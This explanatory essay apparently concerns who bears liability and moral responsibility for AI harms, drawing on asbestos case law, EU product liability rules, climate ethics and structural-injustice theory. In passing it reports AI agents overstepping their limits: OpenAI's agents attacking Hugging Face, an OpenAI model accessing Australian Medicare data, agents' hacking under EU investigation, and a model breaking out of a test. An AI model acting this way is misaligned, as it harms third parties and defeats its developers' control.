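British judges developed a different exception for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. It typically starts at least 30 years after exposure, and doctors don't know whether one fibre or many set it off. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), the victims had breathed asbestos dust at several employers, all of which had broken their duty to protect them. The House of Lords held that victims needed to prove only that an employer had materially increased their risk. Lord Bingham admitted that an employer might have to pay for a cancer it hadn't caused, but thought it would be a much greater injustice to leave the victim with nothing.

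In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the total risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma the same year with the Compensation Act 2006, which makes every employer that wrongly exposed the victim to asbestos jointly and severally liable for the whole loss.

The difference matters most when a liable firm can't pay. Suppose a court sets a family's loss at £200,000. The victim breathed equally dusty air for ten years at firm A, six at firm B and four at firm C. Firm A has gone bankrupt and had no insurance.

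| | Share of the risk | Pays under joint and several liability | Pays according to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bankrupt) | 50% | £0 | £0 |
| B | 30% | £120,000 | £60,000 |
| C | 20% | £80,000 | £40,000 |
| Family receives | | £200,000 | £100,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the family can collect everything from B, which must then recover what it can from C. The table assumes that B and C split A's missing half in the ratio of their own shares, 30 to 20. If B and C instead each pay only for their own share of the risk, the family bears A's half. In one of the cases decided with *Barker*, two insolvent employers accounted for 83.22 percent of a Mr Patterson's exposure, so his family could have recovered only about a sixth of the damages.

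Joint and several liability can be very hard on a minor contributor. In the UK Supreme Court case *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a woman's factory work had raised her risk by only 18 percent over the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The court unanimously dismissed the employer's appeal, according to *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a note on the case by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

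Lord Phillips asked why judges who can calculate an employer's share of the risk should not apply the ordinary test instead of these rules. If an employer contributed 20 percent of the risk, its asbestos probably did not cause the disease, so under the ordinary test it would not be liable. One answer is that the ordinary test would clear all three firms in the example, since none of them contributed more than half the risk.

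This reasoning may not extend to an AI race, in which each company adds to a danger, because Lord Hoffmann insisted in *Barker* that the possible causes must work in the same way. In an earlier case, a premature baby had gone blind, and the cause may have been either doctors carelessly giving him too much oxygen or one of four other conditions. The House of Lords refused to treat the added risk from the oxygen as enough to prove causation. The family of a patient who died after both an AI program and an exhausted nurse missed a symptom would have the same difficulty. The mesothelioma rule also requires that each defendant broke a duty to the victim, so victims could not use it against companies that all behaved properly.

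### Strict liability in an AI supply chain

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), extends strict liability to software. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

In the case of the hospital program that ranked a child with meningitis last, her parents wouldn't need to prove whose job it was to test the program. The software firm would be liable as the manufacturer, and the model's developer would be liable too if a defect in its model had made the program defective. If both were liable, the parents could collect the full damages from either. The hospital would normally be outside the directive unless it had substantially modified the program, but the parents could still sue it for negligence under national law.

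If the parents' claim was plausible, a court could order the companies to hand over relevant evidence, and would presume the program defective if they refused. The court could also presume a defect or a causal link that was likely but excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. The companies could try to rebut these presumptions.

The directive also closes much of the machine-autonomy gap for compensation. Matthias's learning lift behaves in ways its manufacturer can't predict, but a court will consider a product's ability to keep learning when it decides whether the product is defective. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software still under its control. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

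Member states must apply the new rules by December 9, 2026, but Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. A correction from May 2026 specifies that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years. Britain may follow, as the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is consulting until January 14, 2027 on treating software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

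Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face couldn't use it to recover the cost of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, and the directive doesn't cover property they use exclusively for work. A model that breaks out of a test before its release has probably not been placed on the market, and its developer can use that as a defence.

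### The withdrawn directive and its possible return

Victims who can't use the product rules usually have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about bringing it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covered testing and development. Altman has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

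Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the act mainly sets duties that companies must meet before harm occurs, and any fines go to public budgets, not victims. It can still help victims indirectly, because courts will presume a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage. Delaying the act's duties therefore delays this help. Programs that rank emergency patients are high-risk systems under the act, and the EU has postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

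According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since September 30, 2026 gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the company's liability insurer.

### Compensation funds

Even strict liability doesn't help victims if the company responsible no longer exists. Britain's Mesothelioma Act 2014 provides for a fund that pays victims who can't trace their employer or its insurer. The money comes from a levy on employers' liability insurers, even those that never covered the employer at fault. The EU directive allows member states to set up similar schemes for victims of defective products who can't get compensation, preferably without public money. A country could use this permission to create a fund for people injured by defective AI products, paid for by a levy on AI developers.

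### Duties before anyone gets hurt

Regulators can fine a company for breaking a safety rule even if no one was hurt, just as police can ticket a speeding driver who hasn't hit anyone. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike strict liability, these fines apply only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Stanciuc notes that the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacking.

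New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which matter because a company describing its own safety work can leave out embarrassing details. An auditor can check whether the company does what it promised, but a company can pass that check by promising little.

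The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is much softer, because it is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

The accord may still matter in a lawsuit, because courts can treat an industry's own standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A company that signed and then skipped its audit would struggle to argue that audits were impractical. It also couldn't say that competition made outside auditors unaffordable, since its main American rivals had promised to accept them too.

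Legal duties that apply before harm occurs matter most for the largest disasters. If an AI disaster killed a million people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would total $10 trillion, which no AI company could pay. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company no more reason to prevent such a disaster than to prevent a smaller one that would also bankrupt it.

### Harms without a claimant, a defect or a breach

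Suppose a publisher replaces 500 translators with a program that translates well. The translators lose their income, but the program has no defect, and the publisher has broken no duty if it gave them proper notice and severance pay. The EU directive also does not cover job loss as damage. If thousands of firms do the same, translators who never found work will be worse off too, and no one can say which of them would otherwise have had a job.

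Strategic instability may not have a victim until a war starts. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, an AI that finds an enemy's hidden nuclear weapons works as its developer intended, and the developer may have obeyed every law. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems built only for military use. Millions of people are in slightly more danger, but they can't sue under *Fairchild*, because that rule lets a worker exposed to asbestos claim only if he gets the disease.

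Krook proposes strict liability offences for AI developers that cause public harm or systemic risks. These would not require an individual claimant, because a prosecutor can act for the public. But legislators would still have to define the offence, and it is hard to see how they could forbid a company from selling a good translation program or a state from improving its sensors.

A compensation fund comes closer to helping the translators, because it can pay people without proof that anyone did wrong. Legislators could tax AI companies' profits to finance retraining or unemployment benefits, and pay everyone who loses a job without asking whether AI was the reason. To address strategic instability, governments would need to agree on limits with each other before a crisis, because no payment can make up for a nuclear war.

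## What climate ethics offers and where the comparison fails

Philosophers have argued for decades about who is responsible for climate change, and it is among the most thoroughly studied harms that many people cause together. Almost everyone contributes, mostly by doing ordinary things such as heating a house or driving to work. Courts have also begun to decide what a company or state with a small share of the world's emissions owes to the people it endangers.

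### One Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asks whether it is wrong to go for a Sunday afternoon drive just for fun in a car that uses a lot of petrol. He considers a series of moral principles that might forbid the drive and concludes that no defensible principle obliges individuals to cut their emissions.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that the principle against harming others doesn't rule out driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. Climate change results from a vast total of emissions, so it would be just as bad if he stayed at home. He compares the drive to pouring a little water into a river that is going to flood anyway. He thinks other principles do no better. For example, the test "What if everyone did that?" would also forbid people to remain childless.

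Sinnott-Armstrong concedes that it is morally better not to waste petrol, that we might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving in general, and that people who do it regularly should perhaps feel guilty. He also thinks governments ought to act on climate change, so a driver might do more good by campaigning for a petrol tax than by staying at home. But it's hard to see why wasteful drivers should feel guilty unless they did something wrong.

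### Estimating one person's harm

The philosopher John Nolt tried to put a number on the harm that individuals do. According to the Grantham Centre for Sustainable Futures' *Calculating individual contributions to climate change*, he estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two future people. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, explains the arithmetic. An average American's share of the total is about one two-billionth, and climate change may cause the suffering or death of two billion people over the next thousand years:

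$$\frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}\times 2{,}000{,}000{,}000=1$$

Kawall objects that being responsible for a two-billionth of what happens to two billion people is less bad than being responsible for the suffering or death of one person. This seems right if each victim gets only a mild headache. But Parfit's Harmless Torturers don't seem much better than torturers with one victim each.

A different weakness is that Nolt divides up the total harm, when what we want to know is how much worse things are because of one person's emissions. These can differ. Suppose the harm grows with the square of total emissions $E$, so that it equals $cE^2$ for some constant $c$. The average harm per tonne is $cE$, but one more tonne adds about

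$$\frac{d}{dE}\,cE^2=2cE$$

which is twice the average. On this assumption, dividing up the total makes each person's emissions look half as harmful as they are.

State of the Planet, a news site at Columbia University, reports a 2021 estimate by Bressler that starts from additional emissions instead. Another 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide would be expected to cause one death by 2100 through higher temperatures. That is about as much as 3.5 Americans, 15.6 Mexicans or 146.2 Nigerians emit in their lifetimes, so one American's lifetime emissions would cause 0.29 deaths.

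We can apply this to the Sunday drive. Driving a hundred miles in a car that does 15 miles to the gallon emits about 60 kg of carbon dioxide, which comes to one expected death for every 74,000 or so drives. This is more than ten times the risk of a fatal crash over the same distance. Many people would still accept a risk this small, but Sinnott-Armstrong's argument requires the risk to be zero.

The estimated harm from one person's emissions depends heavily on what other people do. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world does very little about climate change, but by only about half a year if its response is moderately strong. His higher estimate is consistent with Bressler's if each death shortens a life by about 22 years.

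Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI. The earlier calculation of 1,000 expected deaths from a model release used an invented probability, whereas climate economists have records of deaths in hot weather. The method still shows what we would need to know, and a developer that claims its next model adds very little risk should be able to explain how it reached that conclusion.

### A perfect moral storm

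In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) asks why people find it so hard to act on climate change even when they know they should. He takes his title from the story of the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat caught in three storms at once.

The global storm is a familiar problem of cooperation. Emissions from any country affect the climate everywhere, no world government can enforce limits, and each country wants the others to cut their emissions. Gardiner says people usually treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, which is somewhat encouraging because countries that also deal with each other over trade and security can often solve such problems by agreeing on enforceable sanctions. But uncertainty about national effects makes cooperation harder, since some governments may hope their own country will do better than others in a warmer world. It is also harder because whole economies depend on fossil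 fuels and the rich countries that emitted most are not the ones most at risk.

The intergenerational storm is worse. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that most of the damage comes later, while the people who burn the fuel get cheap energy now. Gardiner imagines generations that never overlap. Almost every generation would prefer that all of them restrict pollution, but the first has nothing to gain from restricting its own, because nobody before it polluted. Once the first generation pollutes, the second has no reason to hold back. The usual solutions fail because people who aren't born yet can't bargain with the living or punish them.

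The third storm is theoretical. Even our best moral theories have trouble with scientific uncertainty, with people whose existence depends on what we do now, and with animals and nature.

Gardiner thinks these storms together make us vulnerable to moral corruption, by which he means deceiving ourselves and others about what we owe. A government can negotiate a weak agreement, call it a triumph and leave the burden to future generations. He suspects that people like to describe climate change as a conflict between countries because this draws attention away from what the living are doing to future people. In *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2014) replied to critics of his method that his analysis deliberately combines several distinct obstacles, only some of which are problems of game theory.

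The global storm closely resembles an AI race. The intergenerational storm mostly doesn't, because the executives and ministers who run the race could suffer from a disaster themselves within a few years. That gives them a selfish reason for caution that a coal company's directors in 1970 lacked. The exception is a permanent loss of control over AI, which would harm every later generation too.

A company that profits from racing already has a motive to dwell on its rivals' recklessness, though, so moral corruption can arise without a delay of centuries.

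### Is nobody responsible for the climate?

Van de Poel and colleagues used climate change as their example when they defined the problem of many hands in 2011. They wrote that a strictly individual analysis may lead to the conclusion that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change". An article on E-International Relations quotes this line and argues against stopping at that conclusion.

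Van de Poel and colleagues hold that whether a gap in responsibility is morally problematic depends partly on whether the responsibility is backward-looking or forward-looking. Perhaps no driver deserves blame for a heatwave in 2050, but someone may still have a duty to prevent it.

Even blame varies from person to person. A nurse who drives to a night shift in a town with no buses has no reasonable alternative. The Sunday driver has one, and he has known about climate change for years, so his only serious excuse is that his contribution is so small. A government that subsidises coal mines can't use that excuse, because its contribution is large.

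Hormio (2023) distinguishes two reasons for treating climate change as a question of collective responsibility: the problem is inherently collective, and collective entities, such as states, can themselves bear responsibility for it. The second reason matters more for AI. Households burn a lot of fuel themselves, but they don't train frontier models, so almost everything that makes an AI race dangerous involves a company that can make decisions.

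### Who should pay

Blomfield (2023) describes a remedial responsibility as a special obligation to help remedy a problem, which falls only on those who are related to the problem in the right way. Writers on climate change disagree about which relation is the right one, and three principles compete:

- Polluter pays: those who caused the problem should pay in proportion to how much they polluted.
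- Beneficiary pays: those who gained from the pollution should pay, even if they did not pollute.
- Ability to pay: those who can best afford it should pay, whatever their part in the problem.

Suppose an island needs a sea wall that costs €100 million. Country A burned most of the coal, but its industry collapsed and it is now poor. Country B burned little but got rich by lending money to A's mines. Country C burned almost nothing and got rich from tourism. The polluter-pays principle assigns the cost to A, which can't afford it. The beneficiary-pays principle assigns it to B, which can object that its lending was legal and that A chose to dig. The ability-to-pay principle divides it between B and C, although C did almost nothing to cause the problem.

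In practice the disagreement is smaller than this example suggests. Gardiner notes that several writers think the major ethical arguments all imply that developed countries should bear most of the costs, at least at first, because they have emitted the most and can best afford to pay.

The polluter pays principle also requires a way to decide whose pollution it is. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* points out that, for medicines in rivers, even complete information about everyone's behaviour wouldn't settle which contributions should count. The same is true of a tonne of coal, whose emissions might be attributed to the mine that sold it, the power station that burned it or the household that used the electricity.

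The longest-running dispute is about emissions from before people knew of the harm. A mill owner in 1850 didn't know his chimneys were warming the planet, and most people would say he isn't to blame. His defenders add that it's unfair to charge his country under a rule nobody had thought of at the time. Others reply that paying for damage isn't a punishment, just as someone who accidentally spills water on another person's laptop can owe a repair without being punished. Supporters of the beneficiary-pays principle would say his ignorance doesn't matter, because his great-grandchildren still live off the profits.

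The dispute over whether ignorance excuses past emissions matters less every year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published its first report in 1990. Ignorance can't excuse emissions after that year, and they make up more than half of the carbon dioxide that people have released from fossil fuels.

For an AI race, the three principles mostly agree about who is responsible. Frontier developers add to the danger, earn money from the race and have more to spend than almost anyone else, and the states that host them gain tax revenue and power. Many developers warned of the danger themselves, so early ignorance is a weak excuse. The principles disagree only in marginal cases, such as a chip supplier that benefits and can pay but doesn't train any models.

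The purpose of payments is less clear for AI than for climate change. Climate payments can still fund a sea wall after the damage has begun, but no payment would help after human extinction, so AI developers would have to pay beforehand, for inspectors or safety research. The beneficiary-pays principle is then easier to apply than the polluter-pays principle, because accountants can calculate a company's revenue from AI, but nobody can measure its share of the risk.

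### A Peruvian farmer and a German power company

In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE. He is from Huaraz, which lies below a lake that melting glaciers are filling. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he attributed 0.38 percent of the world's emissions since the Industrial Revolution to RWE and asked for about €17,000, the same share of the cost of protecting his property from a flood. *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, by the law firm CMS, notes that he relied on a rule of German property law under which anyone who threatens an owner's property must pay to remove the threat, regardless of fault.

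On May 28, 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed his appeal, but it first rejected several of RWE's defences. RWE argued that its share was too small to matter, and the court answered that a contribution to a harm with many causes must be compared with the other contributions. By this standard RWE is a large emitter, and one study ranks it 42nd among the world's biggest corporate sources of carbon.

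The court also held that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, because a company of its size has to keep up with science. It didn't matter that burning coal was legal and that RWE had permits for it. According to TerraDaily, RWE called this an "irreconcilable contradiction", because the state would be permitting emissions and then making the company pay for them.

Lliuya lost because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his property over the next 30 years at about 1 percent. He wanted the court to multiply this by two to four to allow for future warming, but the court said the experts had already allowed for it, and that even the higher figure would be below 5 percent.

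Both sides claimed victory. RWE (2025), in *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded*, stressed that the court had seen no reason to investigate whether the company's emissions endangered the house. The campaign group Germanwatch, in *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025), emphasised that major emitters can be liable in principle. Both statements are accurate, but the court didn't need its remarks on liability to decide the case, so other judges may disagree with them. In a similar case pending in Switzerland, four Indonesian islanders are suing the cement company Holcim over its 0.42 percent share.

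The comparison with other contributors would be useful in an AI case. It would spare the subscriber, whose payment contributes little compared with a frontier developer's decisions, and it would stop the developer from using the size of the whole industry as an excuse. But the treatment of the 1 percent risk would be a poor rule for AI. A court can reasonably wait for a greater danger when one family might lose its house, but a 1 percent risk is far too high when everyone on earth might die.

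### What the International Court of Justice said

The International Court of Justice wrote in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) that a risk depends on both its probability and its severity, and that states must take more care as either increases. This advisory opinion, which the UN General Assembly requested, isn't binding, but in it the UN's main court explains what the law requires.

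All emissions together produce the danger, and no single source does so alone. But the judges said that a state can have a duty to prevent harm even if its own activity would be insignificant in isolation, and even if its exact share of responsibility is difficult to identify.

A state commits a wrong if it fails to take the measures within its power, including regulating the companies on its territory. Neither emitting nor continued warming is enough on its own to make it responsible. The court didn't address when particular states first broke these duties, so it left the dispute over early emissions open.

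The judges treated responsibility and compensation as separate questions. A state that breaks its duty is responsible whether or not anyone has proved damage, and other states can demand that it stop. A state that wants compensation has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its losses. The court rejected both the argument of some governments that such a link is impossible to prove for climate change and the argument of others that courts should presume it. It added that an injured state can pursue one wrongdoer without pursuing the others.

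IGSD (2026), an environmental law institute, finds the opinion's conclusions "strikingly similar" to those of two other international courts that have given opinions on climate change. As of August 2026, a request for a fourth opinion was pending before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights.

Most of this reasoning would also fit an AI race. A state that lets its developers race couldn't excuse itself by saying that its share of the danger is small or that nobody has been hurt yet. It would also have to try in good faith to reach an agreement with other states. But the court based these duties on environmental treaties and customs, and AI has no comparable body of law.

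The opinion also includes a broader rule from 1949, when the court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into Australian Medicare data. If the American government learned that a developer's agents kept breaking into foreign computers and did nothing, Australia could appeal to this rule even though the harm was not environmental.

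### Damage with a company's name on it

Climate scientists can now connect particular companies to particular losses. Columbia Law School describes three steps: linking greenhouse gases to warming, linking named emitters to shares of those gases, and linking warming to damage or extreme weather. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin combined these steps to estimate that extreme heat due to the emissions of 111 large fossil-fuel producers cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020. Their estimate for Chevron alone ranged from $791 billion to $3.6 trillion.

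These figures include emissions from customers who burned the fuel. That is a reasonable way to count causes, because the oil company and the airline that buys its fuel both contributed to the same tonne of carbon dioxide. But if courts used the same method to set compensation, and charged the oil company, the airline and the passenger each for the whole tonne, they would collect three times the cost of the damage.

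Lawyers would have the same trouble with an AI system that one company trained, another adapted and a third used, though they could often learn far more about what happened. Nobody can follow one of RWE's molecules to a Peruvian glacier, whereas investigators could establish that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A single AI incident may therefore be an easier case than climate damage. But no one can yet calculate how much a company's last three models increased the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

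### Where the two cases differ

| | Climate change | An AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Major contributors | Nearly 200 states, about a hundred large fuel producers and billions of consumers | A handful of frontier developers and the few states that host them |
| Common unit of contribution | A tonne of carbon dioxide, into which scientists convert other gases | None, though computing power is a rough substitute |
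| Cumulative or sudden harm | Mostly cumulative, over decades and centuries | Either, since one release could cause a disaster while job losses build up slowly |
| Scientific agreement | Strong on the cause, weaker on local effects | Weak, even on whether a catastrophe is likely |
| Who benefits | Mostly people alive now, especially in rich countries | Developers, investors and users, who might also be among the victims |

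The biggest problem with the comparison is that AI harms have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne does the same damage whether a careful company or a careless one emits it, so we can add up emissions and divide the cost. The EU's AI Act uses computing power in a similar way, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. That works for deciding which models to inspect, but computing power would be an absurd measure of blame, because a company that spent half of it on safety tests would look worse than if it had skipped them.

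Governments have tried to improve scientific agreement about AI by borrowing from climate policy. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, follows the model of the IPCC. It can collect the evidence, but climate scientists have had more than a century of temperature records to work from, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes.

### Does a handful of developers make it easier?

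In some ways it clearly does. Five chief executives can meet in one room, and none of them can claim to be a drop in the ocean. It also matters more when one of them stops. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-0.98^5\approx 0.096$$

If one developer stops, the total risk falls to about 7.8 percent, so a single company can remove almost a fifth of the danger. No Sunday driver can reduce the danger of climate change by anything close to that share. This calculation assumes that the other four companies don't speed up or take over the fifth company's customers. A company that refuses to stop will say that they would.

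AI differs from climate change in that one careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster. If 190 countries cut their emissions and one small country refuses, the planet still gets nearly all the benefit. If four of five AI developers stop, the fifth could still leave, say, a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and the chance may be higher if that developer is the most reckless.

The number of developers may also grow. If 20 developers each had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 33 percent, and 20 developers would have to sign an agreement instead of five. An agreement is therefore probably easiest to reach now.

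Ozone depletion may be a better comparison for AI than climate change. In the 1980s a fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and it fell steeply. But those companies could sell substitutes that did nearly the same job. AI developers would need something similar, such as less powerful models that customers would still pay for, or limits would cost them much more than the treaty cost the chemical companies.

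## The charge that structural explanations shield companies

A critic could extend Gardiner's suspicion about climate change to the AI race and say that talk of rivalry distracts from people's own conduct. If an AI system causes a disaster and we blame "competitive incentives", we leave out the executives who chose to release the system, the lobbyists who fought the rules that might have stopped them, and the investors who made money. We also make the incentives sound as if they arose on their own, when some of these people helped create them.

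### Organised irresponsibility and accountability sinks

The charge is older than the AI debate. In the 1980s, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote about "organised irresponsibility", which Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, explains as a system in which people and organisations together produce risks but avoid responsibility for them. Work is so specialised and interdependent that everyone is "cause and effect, and thus non-cause". The American sociologist C. Wright Mills had used the phrase in 1951. He thought that people in pre-capitalist societies could see who was powerful and knew whom to rebel against, whereas modern power is anonymous.

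Beck's phrase "organised irresponsibility" sounds like an accusation, but his account can also serve as an excuse. He applied it to global markets after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, arguing that no participant was strong enough to change the overall flow and none could be blamed for the social harm. If that is right, nobody organised the irresponsibility. The accusation fits better when somebody did organise it, for example when a builder hires through six subcontractors so that he never learns how the workers live.

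The writer Dan Davies calls some arrangements of this kind "accountability sinks". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reining in the Unaccountability Machine* describes them as mechanisms that remove accountability from a system, so that outsiders struggle to tell who is responsible when it fails. For example, if an insurer rejects your claim, the clerk on the phone can only read out a rule, and you can't reach whoever wrote it.

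According to Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision to the extent that they can change it. This rightly excuses a clerk who cannot change the decision. But a company could abuse the principle by arranging things so that nobody can change its decisions. We therefore also have to ask who made that arrangement.

Davies doesn't think that every sink is a trick. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, he writes that managers create some of them to protect themselves, while others appear because an organisation makes decisions on a huge scale. He takes an example from a book by Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. One can blame:

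- engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket boosters, for ignoring warnings about rubber seals in cold weather
- poor communication between Thiokol and NASA
- NASA's change from stopping a launch over any concern to going ahead unless someone could identify a specific danger
- a space policy that left NASA competing for money with a missile defence programme.

Davies thinks explanations at different levels can all be true at once, and that people who ask who is *really* to blame may get no answer. He adds that the level investigators choose depends a lot on whom they want to find responsible.

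But this list gives us more suspects, because somebody changed NASA's launch rule and somebody set its budget. The first item is also unfair, because Thiokol's engineers argued against the launch the night before and their managers overruled them.

### Who could have changed the structure

In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, McKeown argues that Young paid too little attention to power. In Young's story, Sandy and her children face homelessness although everyone may have treated her decently. McKeown replies that landlords gain from high rents, and that they and the government could do something about evictions. For example, a programme in the South Bronx gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86 percent of cases.

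McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice:

- It is pure if nobody intended it, nobody could have foreseen it and nobody is able to remedy it.
- It is avoidable if powerful agents could have foreseen it and could remedy it, but don't. Her example is the shortage of affordable housing.
- It is deliberate if powerful agents keep it going because they benefit. Her example is sweatshops, which she says clothing multinationals perpetuate by lobbying, setting the industry's standards themselves and adopting lax codes of conduct.

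McKeown doubts that any pure cases of structural injustice exist, though climate change might be one. Young thought people connected to a structural injustice share a responsibility that involves no blame. McKeown disagrees about powerful agents, whom she holds morally responsible if they perpetuate an injustice or fail to remedy it when they could.

An AI race isn't a pure case, because the people running it have publicly warned about the danger and governments could restrain it. Whether it would be avoidable or deliberate is less clear. The philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi objects that McKeown doesn't analyse intention enough, and this matters for AI. A clothing company profits from the low wages themselves, whereas an AI company profits from speed and would probably be ruined by a disaster. If an AI company lobbies to keep the race fast, it maintains the structure deliberately without intending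 the harm. It is still to blame for putting profit first, as a pub landlord would be if he campaigned against roadside breath tests to protect his sales, even though he didn't want anyone to die.

In the same book, the political theorist Jude Browne proposes defining structural injustice as injustice that nobody can trace to agents at fault. Political remedies for it, then, shouldn't rely on finding culprits. Her definition may suit the housing market, but a handful of companies lead an AI race and their decisions are often public, so much of the race would not count as structural.

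### "Accident" or "structural"

Few critics seem to have aimed the charge at structural accounts of AI risk by name. The clearest example comes from the comments under a blog post by the machine learning researcher David Krueger, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023). Krueger objected to sorting existential risks from AI ("x-risk") into accidents and misuse. He thought that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and deployed the technology, although they should have known better. He also thought that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He considered most of the risk structural.

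Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the words have the opposite connotations when a company deploys a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. He agreed that "accident" can sound blameless in other situations.

Krueger called this a good point but still thought that "structural" was often the better description of reality. He worried that without it, people would tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

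Other commenters doubted that the words matter so much. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the presidential commission on the 1979 "accident" at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger warned that an engineer who hears "recklessness" may decide he isn't to blame because he doesn't feel reckless at work.

Krueger's post shows that someone can call a risk structural and still accuse people of negligence. Shah's point was about how listeners interpret such explanations, and a few commenters' impressions are weak evidence about that. Researchers could test it by describing the same crash in different words to two groups and asking each how much the company is to blame.

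### Blame that lands on the wrong person

The search for an individual culprit can also shield companies. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, its operator can absorb the blame even if she had little control over it. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

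Within two weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island, a newspaper headline blamed it mainly on human error. Operators had shut off the emergency pumps, but the information they had in the control room about the cooling water was misleading. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had also been causing trouble for weeks while managers kept the reactor running. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, American news reports concentrated on the pilots, who had lost control once the plane's speed sensors iced up. Airbus already knew about the problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that plane.

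Elish also discusses the Uber crash. Before federal investigators had published a preliminary report, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she might seek charges against the operator. Prosecutors charged the operator in 2020, the year Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

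The press blamed the computer and not the technician for the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, an exception to the tendency to blame the operator. Elish attributes this partly to timing, because the public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This is a good reason to distrust early claims about who is to blame for an AI disaster.

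Even a correct conviction can give an incomplete account of what caused a harm. The trial over a deadly 2007 accident at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin exposed serious faults by individuals. But Galantino argues that focusing on a few dangerous people excuses everyone else and leaves the organisational causes unaddressed.

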